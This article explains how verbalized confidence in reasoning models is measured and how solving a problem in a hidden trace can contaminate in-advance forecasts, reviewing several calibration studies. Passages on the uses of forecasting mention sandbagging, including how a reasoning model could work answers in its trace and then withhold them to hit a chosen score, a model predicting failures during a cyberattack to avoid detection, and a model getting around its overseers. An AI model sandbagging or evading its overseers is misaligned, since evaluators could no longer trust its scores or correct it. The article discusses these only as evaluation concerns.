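# When reasoning models answer confidence questions by solving the problem: what self-reported confidence then measures

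## Confidence questions, reasoning models and the scores used to grade them

A user can ask a language model how likely it is to solve a problem, or how sure it is of an answer it has given, and the model replies with a probability. Researchers compare many such probabilities with the model's results to find out whether the model can accurately assess its own abilities. Their interest is partly practical, since someone deciding whether to give a model a costly task would like to know its chances of success first. It is harder to say what these probabilities measure when a model writes out its reasoning before replying.

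A constructed example shows the difficulty. A user asks a model for the chance that it can correctly work out 48 × 73 − 1,259, and asks for only a percentage in reply. The model first solves the problem in text the user does not see. It calculates that 48 × 73 is 3,504 and that subtracting 1,259 leaves 2,245. It checks the product by subtracting 146 from 50 × 73, which is 3,650, and gets 3,504 again. It then replies "97%".

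The user wanted a forecast, but the model reported something closer to a pupil's confidence in a sum already done and checked. This confidence would probably have been lower if the check had failed. The reply doesn't show that the model had already worked through the problem.

### One trace for every request

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, called the trace, before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how to train one. For a first model, R1-Zero, the developers put every training question in a template that began by describing a conversation in which "the user asks a question, and the Assistant solves it". The template required the model to write its reasoning and its answer between separate pairs of markers. The model wrote 16 outputs per question, and a program checked the final answers by comparing them with a known result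 in mathematics or by running test cases on code. Correct answers and correct formatting earned reward, and training made outputs that scored above the average for their question more likely. No one graded the reasoning itself. Over the run, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew steadily longer, though no one had asked for longer ones.

A model trained this way answers a request for a percentage as it answers a request for the product of two numbers, by writing a trace and then a reply. When the prompt contains a problem with a checkable answer, the trace is likely to contain work towards that answer, because training rewarded such work. That last point is an inference, since DeepSeek-AI did not test confidence questions, and the later R1 model also trained on general requests with other kinds of reward. The trace's effect on the reply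 is less doubtful. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) based on all the text before it, so once the trace contains 2,245 and a successful check, they can influence the "97%".

Commercial models also reason before they reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of a request for the capital of France at low reasoning effort. The output opens with a reasoning item, whose summary names Paris before the reply does. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for the Claude models, gives an example in which the summarised trace uses three lines of Euclid's algorithm to find that the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 is 21, before the reply begins. Neither example is a confidence question, but they show how soon after reading an easy problem a model can have the answer. Claude models in the adaptive setting can skip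 the trace on simple requests, so they do not always attempt the problem before replying.

Evaluators often cannot check whether a model solved the problem when asked for its confidence. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning trace but offers a summary on request. Anthropic returns a summary written by a second model or, by default on many models, an empty field. On several Claude models, developers cannot turn the trace off.

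### Before an attempt and after one

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, distinguish "in-advance" from "after-the-fact" confidence. In-advance confidence is the model's stated chance of success before any attempt. After-the-fact confidence is its stated chance that an answer it has already produced is correct. An attempt is any work toward answering the underlying problem, whether in the trace or in the reply. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that psychologists draw a similar distinction between people's judgments of their own performance before, during and after a task.

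In the constructed example, the question asks for confidence in advance, but the model gives confidence after the fact, or something very near it. Contamination occurs when the outcome of an attempt influences a number that was meant to be confidence in advance. Whether this has happened depends on the content of the trace, not the wording of the question. A trace that reads "two-digit multiplication and one subtraction, models rarely miss these" contains no attempt, so 97% after it would be a real forecast. Some traces fall in between, such as one that identifies the right algorithm for a coding problem but stops before writing any code.

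Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, describe a "reasoning contamination effect" that occurs when a prompt explicitly asks for both an answer and a confidence level. They tested three families of small models without long reasoning traces, using an answer-only prompt, a confidence-only prompt and a joint prompt. They then compared the direction in the models' internal activations that goes with high stated confidence to the direction that goes with being right. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the two directions were weakly aligned under the confidence-only prompt (a cosine similarity of up to +0.26) and opposed under the joint prompt (down to −0.63). For reasoning models, contamination has a different meaning: the model attempts the problem without being asked to.

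### P(IK) and P(True)

Researchers were measuring both kinds of confidence before reasoning models existed. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic named each kind and measured each with a separate procedure, using models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters.

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The researchers sampled an answer from the model, put it back under the question as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability the model gave to option (A) as its next output, rather than asking it for a percentage. Without worked examples in the prompt, the values were close to 50% and poorly calibrated. They improved when the prompt included examples, and on short-answer tasks also when it showed the model several of its other sampled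 answers. P(True) measures confidence in an answer already given, because the prompt always includes a proposed answer.

P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, judged from the question alone. To obtain it, the researchers added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal state into a single number, and fine-tuned the model and head together. For each trivia question in the training data, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set received 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The head therefore learned to predict a success rate, the share of repeated runs in which the model gets a question right.

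The head gave its score, P(IK), at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so no written attempt could have shaped the score. The model may still have retrieved a fact while processing the question, so P(IK) is not fully independent of the answer. These models also did not produce long reasoning traces. They wrote step-by-step working only when prompted to, as in their answers to GSM8k, a set of school mathematics word problems, and that working came after the head had given its score.

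Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking the model to state its confidence, as people now do with reasoning models. They trained a model to respond to "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Early experiments did not show the gains they had hoped for on unfamiliar tasks, and they continued with the value head, though they thought the verbal approach was worth revisiting.

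Their finding that P(IK) rose when the prompt included useful text bears on the later dispute. For an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, placing an encyclopedia article on the Idaho hall before the question raised P(IK) from 18% to 78%. On the word problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt revealed more of a worked solution. It was lower when the solution was one of the model's own that had ended in a wrong answer, although such hints still partly misled the model. A reasoning model's trace puts the same kind of text in its context, except that the model wrote it a moment earlier.

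The researchers also tested whether P(IK) reflects self-knowledge, meaning information a model has about its own abilities beyond what the question's general difficulty reveals. A model could score well just by learning which questions are hard for everybody. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions only B got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. Each model's average was slightly higher on the questions it got right, so self-knowledge seems to have contributed something to P(IK), though general difficulty may account for much of it.

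### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a model faces *n* questions, states confidence *pᵢ* on question *i*, and gets it right (*cᵢ* = 1) or wrong (*cᵢ* = 0). Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures whether the stated figures agree with how often the model succeeds. The evaluator sorts the questions into *M* bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

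$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - c_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Always stating 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. If a model's true success rate on a question is *q*, stating *p* gives an average Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). This is smallest when *p* = *q*, so overstating or understating confidence makes the average score worse.

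AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates successes from failures. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. For *n₊* successes and *n₋* failures:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}(p_i>p_j)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(p_i=p_j)\Bigr)$$

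Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The actual size of the numbers is irrelevant to AUROC, since only their order counts.

The table shows five invented questions, three of which the model answers correctly, and three ways it might have stated its confidence. Each distinct confidence value has its own bin.

| Question | Outcome | Varied forecast | Always the average | After solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
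| 1 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 2 | right | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 3 | right | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.97 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| **ECE** | | 0.16 | 0 | 0.058 |
| **Brier** | | 0.128 | 0.24 | 0.005 |
| **AUROC** | | 0.92 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the varied forecast, the two questions at 0.9 were both right (a gap of 0.1), the two at 0.7 split evenly (a gap of 0.2), and the one at 0.2 was wrong (a gap of 0.2). Weighting these gaps by bin size gives an ECE of 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.16. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.01, 0.09, 0.49 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.128. Of the six pairs of a success and a failure, the success has the higher confidence in five and the two are tied in the sixth. Counting the tie as half gives an AUROC of 5.5/6, or about 0.92. ECE depends on the choice of bins. With all five questions in a single bin, it would be |0.6 − 0.68| = 0.08 instead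 of 0.16.

The model that always states its average accuracy has a perfect ECE, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6. But every pair is a tie, so AUROC is exactly 0.5, and its stated confidence doesn't help anyone choose which questions to trust it with. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) warn about this limit of ECE in *CALIBER* and therefore report all three scores together. Confidence can also separate questions better than chance and still be badly calibrated. When Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia alone and tested it on a story-completion task, AUROC was 0.606, somewhat better than chance, but the P(IK) scores were so uniformly low that the Brier score was 0.431, far worse than stating 50% every time.

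The model in the last column works each problem before reporting its confidence, and reports lower confidence when it notices that the work has gone wrong. On problems where repeated runs have the same outcome, it will beat an honest forecaster on Brier score and AUROC. But before starting, it may have been no better at predicting its success than the model that answers 60% for every problem. An evaluator can't determine from any of the three scores whether it was better.

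### Four views and three disputed questions

Researchers disagree about whether it is a problem for a model to solve a question before stating its confidence. Barkan and colleagues think solving first distorts the measurement, so they set the reasoning budget to zero on single-step coding tasks to prevent it. A second view is that solving first is sensible, because trying a problem is a sound way to judge whether one can do it. Finlay and colleagues hold that confidence before solving and confidence after it are different quantities, and that a model should report both. A fourth view is that the stated number can't be trusted, and that confidence should instead be inferred from the model's choices or internal activations.

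Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Can a person or a model judge their chances of solving a problem without starting to solve it? Can an evaluator keep a model from solving it, given that *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found visible working in replies even with the thinking mode switched off? And does the model's stated confidence reflect its own abilities, or only how difficult the question looks?

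## The view that solving first spoils the measurement

Barkan and colleagues want a model to judge its chances before it attempts a task because that is when someone has to decide whether it should try. A long task takes time and money even if it fails, and the failure may cause further losses. A team that gives an AI agent an overnight job on its code would like to know the odds of success before the job starts. If the agent could only work out its confidence by doing the job, the estimate would come too late for that decision, by which time the team could simply run the tests.

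Their security example is a model that someone has told to carry out a cyberattack. A failed action can lead to detection, so a model that can predict its failures is more dangerous than an equally skilled one that can't. The same goes for a model that tries to get around its overseers.

Evaluators mostly study short tasks, though, which a model can try in its trace with little compute. The reason to forecast such a task is to learn how well the model would forecast a long one. If it makes the short forecast by solving the task, its score won't carry over to the overnight job, which it cannot solve before deciding whether to start. This seems to be the best argument for requiring confidence in advance even where solving first would be harmless.

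The argument fits another of their applications less well: sandbagging, or deliberately scoring below one's real ability on an evaluation. They argue that to hit a chosen score, a model has to predict which questions it can solve, and that an overconfident model will land below its target. But on a test of short questions, a reasoning model can work out each answer in its trace and then decide whether to give it, so it hardly needs to predict.

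### An AUROC of 0.85 without any foresight

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right but can't predict which 60 before solving them. When asked how likely it is to get each problem right, it solves the problem in its trace and checks the result. It reports 90% when the check passes and 30% when it doesn't. Suppose also that a second run on the same problem always ends the same way.

| | Check passes (reports 90%) | Check fails (reports 30%) |
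|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong answers | 8 | 32 |

The 60 right and 40 wrong answers form 60 × 40 = 2,400 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 32 = 1,728 of them, and the two are tied in 54 × 8 + 6 × 32 = 624, which count half. AUROC is therefore (1,728 + 312) / 2,400 = 0.85. The 62 answers at 90% are right 87% of the time and the 38 at 30% are right 16% of the time, which gives an ECE of 0.62 × 0.029 + 0.38 × 0.142, or about 0.07. An evaluator who saw only the percentages would conclude that the model knows its abilities well.

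If the model had answered without solving anything, it could only have said 60% every time, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 and an ECE of zero. An evaluator who relied on ECE would therefore have preferred those answers to the ones given after solving, even though the latter are better for choosing between problems.

The mistake can cost money. Suppose each attempt costs 70 cents and each right answer earns a dollar. Attempting all 100 problems costs $70 and earns $60. A manager who sees an AUROC of 0.85 might plan to attempt only the problems where the model reports 90% confidence, spending $43.40 to earn $54. But the model has to attempt all 100 problems to identify those, which costs the full $70. Without foresight, the best policy is to decline every problem.

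The result changes if attempts take little effort and only wrong submissions do much harm. The model can then attempt all 100 problems, withhold the 38 answers that failed its check, and avoid submitting 32 of its 40 wrong answers. So the case for judging in advance depends on whether the main concern is wasted attempts or wrong submissions.

### How the request becomes an attempt

An evaluator can't ask about a particular problem without showing it to the model. The prompt that Barkan and colleagues used for single-step tasks contains the full text of a programming problem, followed by the question about confidence. The system message includes "Please do not solve the problem", a warning that failing later would be "a very costly mistake", and an instruction to consider very carefully whether the model could succeed. The reply may contain only a percentage. A model without a trace therefore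 has nowhere to write a solution, but a reasoning model can still write one in its trace, which the format rule doesn't limit.

Training may explain why reasoning models solve a problem when asked only for their confidence. DeepSeek-AI documented rewarding models for solving such problems, but it is conjecture that the habit persists when the prompt asks for a percentage and tells the model not to solve the problem. Barkan and colleagues write that reasoning models "can solve entire single-step tasks in hidden chain-of-thought", but they don't report how often models did so when asked for their confidence.

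Solving the problem is also an effective way to reach an accurate confidence number, as the 100 problems show, and a model told to consider its chances very carefully has some reason to try it. This does not show that training taught any model to solve for that purpose. R1-Zero's training did not reward accurate confidence, so in a model trained like that, the tendency to solve would have to come from habit.

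*ReFIne* (2025) provides the best evidence that an attempt in the trace can change the confidence a model reports. The paper describes a method for training reasoning models to assess their own work at the end of a response. The researchers inserted errors or incoherent text into a trained model's traces, before the self-assessment, and had the model state its confidence again. The final answer stayed the same, but average confidence fell. The effect may be weaker in models without this training.

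Putting the confidence figure before the answer also does not show that the model formed its confidence separately from its reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) had models write their reasoning, then a confidence figure, then the answer, yet the paper lists as a limitation that the confidence may be "co-produced with the rationale".

Attempting the problem first doesn't always raise a model's stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) measured confidence in several ways in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. When these models reasoned before answering, they assigned higher probability to the tokens of their own answers. The proposed explanation is that the final answer becomes more predictable as the trace settles on a conclusion. Self-reported confidence did not rise systematically, and longer traces were associated with lower confidence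 on every measure.

### Training on confidence brought out checking

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, found a link between confidence and self-checking that they had not trained the models to show. They used two small models without long reasoning traces, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. For each of about 750 GSM8K word problems, they sampled ten worked solutions from the model and counted how many ended in the right answer. A problem with seven right answers got a confidence label of 70.

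They then fine-tuned the model to write its reasoning, its answer and a confidence score, in that order, but computed the training loss on the confidence score alone:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in T_c} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q)$$

Here *q* is the question, *T_c* is the set of token positions that hold the confidence score, and *y_{<t}* is everything before token *t*, including the reasoning and the answer. Lowering this loss makes the labelled score more probable given the preceding text, but no example showed the model how to check its work.

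The fine-tuned Llama checked its work anyway. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, found self-checking phrases such as "recalculate" in 20% of the Llama model's outputs, compared with less than 1.5% before training. When the model reported the lowest confidence, its outputs were nearly five times as long as the original model's average.

| Model and test | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) |
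|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.207 → 0.057 | 0.255 → 0.145 | 68.7% → 71.3% | 227 → 289 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 0.50 → 0.68 | 0.193 → 0.055 | 0.292 → 0.229 | 67.9% → 69.6% | 250 → 292 |
| Llama, MATH-500 (not in training) | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.473 → 0.178 | 0.480 → 0.306 | 41.2% → 56.6% | 417 → 559 |

The labels had to be correct for this to work. When Jang and colleagues assigned them at random, the Llama's outputs on GSM8K were 49 tokens shorter than with correct labels, close to their original length, and most of the accuracy gain disappeared.

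The loss scores the confidence tokens given whatever text came before them, and does not reward writing a check. The extra checking must therefore have come about indirectly, through changes to weights that also produce the reasoning. The loss doesn't support the interpretation that the model learned to check because checking improves confidence scores. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate confidence would favour checking directly, but this experiment did not use it.

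The set-up asked for both an answer and a confidence, so the models were supposed to solve the problem. The result links confidence training to more checking *within* an attempt. It remains a guess that such training would make a model attempt a problem without being asked.

But in one of their own tests, the trained Llama's confidence was about equally well calibrated before and after it wrote out its reasoning. They conclude that the model relies mainly on an internal sense of uncertainty, not on its written work. If so, a model trained on its own success rates may have little need to solve the problem first. The comparison covers only calibration, though, not discrimination.

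### Forecasts on single-step coding tasks

The first of Barkan and colleagues' three experiments is the most direct test of confidence in advance. They used the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model writes a Python function to a given specification. For each task, they asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families only for the chance of success. In a separate request they asked for the code, which they ran through tests to mark it right or wrong.

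Separate requests also help when correcting a model's stated confidence. Miao and Ungar tried to do this by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the model's internal activations. When the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same output, the more they shifted the rating, the more the model's accuracy fell. They moved the rating to a separate run so that correcting it would not interfere with the solving.

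Several of the models in the BigCodeBench experiment could reason before replying: GPT 5.1, Claude Opus 4 and the Claude Sonnet models from 3.7 to 4.5. Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget for these models to zero tokens to make them give a forecast without reasoning first. Some models still write out their working when thinking is off, but they can't do so in a reply that consists of a single percentage.

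They measured overconfidence as the average stated chance of success minus the share of tasks solved. In the 100-problem example, the model's average stated chance was 67.2% and it solved 60%, so it was overconfident by about 7 points. All the models they tested were overconfident. Within the Claude family, more capable models were steadily less overconfident, and AUROC appeared to rise with capability. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend on either measure. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts separated solved from unsolved tasks better than chance, but most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several of the Llama and GPT models. The paper plots these results without printing each model's values.

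The scored coding attempts very probably ran with thinking off, as the forecasts did. The appendix gives no separate reasoning setting for them, but the paper's limitations section says that this experiment and the next one excluded hidden chain-of-thought. If thinking had been on for the attempts, each model would have been predicting the results of a more capable version of itself.

That makes the comparison fair, but the results therefore describe reasoning models with their reasoning switched off, which is not how most people use them. The forecast question may have added a further bias, because it referred to "a single attempt to generate a solution" without specifying that the model would have to work without its reasoning trace. A forecast that assumed the usual reasoning would have been too high. This can't fully explain the overconfidence, since models that don't produce a trace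 were also overconfident.

### One-dollar contracts

The second experiment tested whether experience improves forecasts and the decisions based on them. The model played a software contractor. Each contract was a BigCodeBench task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its likelihood of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the outcome, and all of this stayed in its context for the next contract. No task appeared twice in a sequence, so the model never made a forecast about a task it had already attempted there.

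Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every tested model had solved and 193 that every one had failed, and they used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. (They adjusted the pools slightly for GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.) Half the contracts were therefore good. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract. Since the tested models had all solved or all failed each task, a good result would not show self-knowledge.

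Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT 4.1 reacted differently to their failures. By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, the right proportion, and its profits rose. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. Among the other models, the Sonnet line and GPT 4.5 improved their profits most, while Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet. Even after eight contracts, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50% on average.

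Sonnet 3.5 hadn't become any better at telling good contracts from bad ones, since its AUROC did not improve. It had become choosier, and its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate did. Barkan and colleagues put this down to risk aversion, which they estimated from the confidence level at which each model switched from declining to accepting. At that level, *p*, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value it places on having *w* dollars, then

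$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A contractor who valued every dollar equally would switch at 50%. One who switched at 70% would value the next dollar at only 0.3/0.7, or 43%, of the last one. Every model tested was risk-averse in this sense. The models' decisions also nearly always followed a consistent threshold, so they chose more or less sensibly given the confidence they stated. Most of the lost profit came from overconfidence.

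The researchers take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. That may be too generous, because the required format put the likelihood first and the decision straight after it. A model that had just written "35%" would probably write "NO" next, whether or not the 35% reflected any information about its abilities.

### Confidence during long tasks

The main limitation of the first two experiments was that they switched reasoning off. The third avoided this by using tasks too long to solve within a reasoning trace. Barkan and colleagues ran 499 of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to explore a code repository, edit files and run commands to fix each issue. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls. It estimated its chance of fixing the issue after every call, and gave a final estimate after submitting its work. Four of the ten models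 ran with reasoning on: o1, GPT 5.1 at medium effort, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5 with 4,096 tokens each.

The earliest estimate in this design came after the first tool call, so it was not strictly made in advance. It comes close to an advance estimate, because one command reveals little about a large repository and a model can't test a fix before writing it.

Most models' estimates did not improve as they learned more about each task, contrary to what the researchers expected. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT 4o became much less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher at the end than at the first step for four of the ten models: GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning off. The Sonnet models got better at separating successes from failures in the early steps, but then became worse at it than they had been at the start. Their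 confidence rose quickly on issues they went on to fix, but it also rose slowly on issues they didn't. Several Sonnet models regained much of their ability to separate the two when they reflected on the work they had submitted.

The models that reasoned did about as well as the others or worse, both on overconfidence and on AUROC, even though the system message told every model that the aim was to estimate accurately rather than to fix issues. The newest models in the study, GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, date from late 2025, and the researchers warn that calibration could improve quickly.

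These results suggest that working on a task does not always lead to an accurate confidence estimate. It does in the 100-problem example, because the model finishes each problem and has a check that usually catches its errors. An agent halfway through a software fix has not finished and has no such check, and its work so far seems to raise its confidence whether or not the fix is good. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering short questions than before. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) makes a similar comparison for coding agents before and after a task.

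So an attempt to solve the problem, hidden in the trace, could make a model look better at forecasting than it is, or more overconfident than it would have been in advance. An evaluator who can't see the trace can't tell which has happened, and so can't correct the score. That is a good reason to prevent the attempt, if possible.

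## The view that solving first is a sound way to judge

The case for letting a reasoning model solve the problem first rests on why users ask for a percentage. They usually want to know whether to rely on the model, so the best number is the one that most closely tracks whether the model is right, however the model arrived at it. Similarly, a client who asks a translator whether she can handle a legal letter would hardly object if she tried a paragraph before replying.

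A second argument is that reasoning is part of a reasoning model's ability, so the forecasts Barkan and colleagues collected with reasoning off describe a weaker system than the one people use. Reasoning might also help the model judge its chances of success, as it helps with algebra.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect a gain. Let *q* be the chance that the model gets a question right, given only the question, and let *r* be the chance given the question and the trace. Averaged over the traces the model might write, *r* equals *q*. Subtracting the average Brier score of a forecaster who always reports *r* from that of one who always reports *q* gives

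$$E[q(1-q)] - E[r(1-r)] = E[(r-q)^2]$$

Solving first can't worsen the expected Brier score of a model that accurately reports its probability of being right given what it knows. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 60% of runs. A check passes in 60% of runs, and the answer is then right 90% of the time. When the check fails, the answer is right 15% of the time. Reporting 60% in every run gives an expected Brier score of 0.24, while reporting 90% or 15% depending on the check improves it to 0.105.

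But real models report their confidence imperfectly, and a long trace might also raise a model's confidence in a wrong answer. Whether solving first helps in practice therefore has to be tested.

### Better calibration in most of 36 comparisons

The main evidence for this view comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025). The researchers compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts built on the same four base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions, and the other four datasets are the maths and non-maths parts of two hard multiple-choice tests, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

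They prompted every model to work out an answer, then assess its confidence in it, then choose one of ten levels from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence on their own, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the trace to make them do it.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 pairings of model and dataset. The factual questions are the most informative, because reasoning hardly helps a model answer them. On NonambigQA, several reasoning models were less accurate than their counterparts but had better confidence scores:

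| NonambigQA | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.303 → 0.241 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → OR1-Preview | 51.7% → 47.0% | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.303 → 0.247 | 0.720 → 0.759 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.269 → 0.251 | 0.643 → 0.721 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.302 → 0.289 | 0.721 → 0.743 |

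Accuracy went down here, so a rise in accuracy can't explain the lower ECE. If an overconfident model always states 90%, its ECE falls whenever its accuracy rises, even though it has learned nothing about its errors.

The count of 33 is slightly high. The three exceptions that Yoon and colleagues list are cases where the non-reasoning model had the higher AUROC. R1-Distill-Qwen also had a higher ECE than its counterpart on the MMLU-Pro maths questions (0.105 against 0.094), which would make the count 32. A more serious problem is that the published figures for QwQ and for Qwen3 in thinking mode are identical on all six datasets, probably because of a copying error. This matters because Qwen3 can run with thinking on or off, which makes it the only pair with the same weights on both sides. Separate figures for Qwen3 are available from a side test in which models chose a phrase with no probability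 attached. In that test, thinking raised its AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA.

### Stopping the trace partway

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace off at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to its full length, and had the model immediately give its answer and confidence at each cut. They used only the factual questions, where stopping early barely changes accuracy.

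One question was which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. R1-Distill-Qwen gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every cut, but its confidence rose after it recalled that Cleisthenes had created the council, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected him.

Across the two datasets, the reasoning models' scores improved steadily as the trace went on, and the trend was statistically significant in nearly every case. Most of the non-reasoning models showed no trend, and a few got worse.

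The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to find out which parts mattered. GPT-4.1 rewrote the traces for two of the edits. One removed hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", and the other kept only the steps that led directly to the final answer.

| R1-Distill-Qwen's trace | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA | AUROC, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
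| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without exploration and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Removing exploration and backtracking worsened ECE the most. But in the printed example, about which country awards the Order of the Elephant, the edit also removed every hedge, and removing hedges alone raises ECE. The loss of hedges does not explain the lower AUROC, because AUROC rose when only the hedges were removed. In that case, the model stated almost nothing but 95% or 65%, and the 95% answers were generally right. So considering alternatives seems to help a model separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

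The explicit assessment of confidence contributed rather little. Most of the benefit came from thinking about the question.

Non-reasoning models also improved when the prompt included three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces as examples to imitate. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796 and its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, with accuracy almost unchanged. All three models tested improved on both datasets. These gains look larger because the baseline split the task over two turns, and the models had a higher AUROC with the single prompt used in the main experiment. Compared with that prompt, AUROC still improved in five of the six cases, but Qwen2.5's fell from 0.720 to 0.696 on NonambigQA.

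### Obscure facts and persistent errors

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models' confidence was less reliable than that of ordinary instruction-tuned models on some questions. The paper tested two kinds of reasoning model, one trained to imitate a stronger model's traces and the other trained with reinforcement learning. The questions covered competition mathematics (AIME), science (GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA), logic puzzles (LiveBench) and facts (SimpleQA and FreshQA).

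On mathematics, science and logic, the reasoning models were clearly better calibrated. DeepSeek-R1's ECE on AIME was 0.136, against 0.570 for DeepSeek-V3, and its AUROC was 0.942, against 0.798. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, imitation training worsened the smaller models' calibration, and reinforcement learning only partly reversed this. The arrows in the table run from the instruction-tuned model to the imitation-trained one and then to the one with reinforcement learning, except for DeepSeek, which has no middle step.

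| | ECE, GPQA-Diamond | ECE, SimpleQA | Questions declined, SimpleQA and FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B models | 0.469 → 0.244 → 0.225 | 0.625 → 0.719 → 0.705 | 1,136 → 102 → 103 |
| 32B models | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.623 → 0.702 → 0.624 | 2,492 → 76 → 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 0.354 → 0.082 | 0.515 → 0.324 | 480 → 81 |

The last column counts against the view that reasoning gives a model a better sense of what it can do. The reasoning models almost stopped declining questions. When the 32B reasoning models answered questions that the instruction-tuned model had declined, they got fewer than 4% right, so declining had usually been sensible. ECE doesn't reflect this loss, because Zeng and colleagues computed it only on the questions each model attempted.

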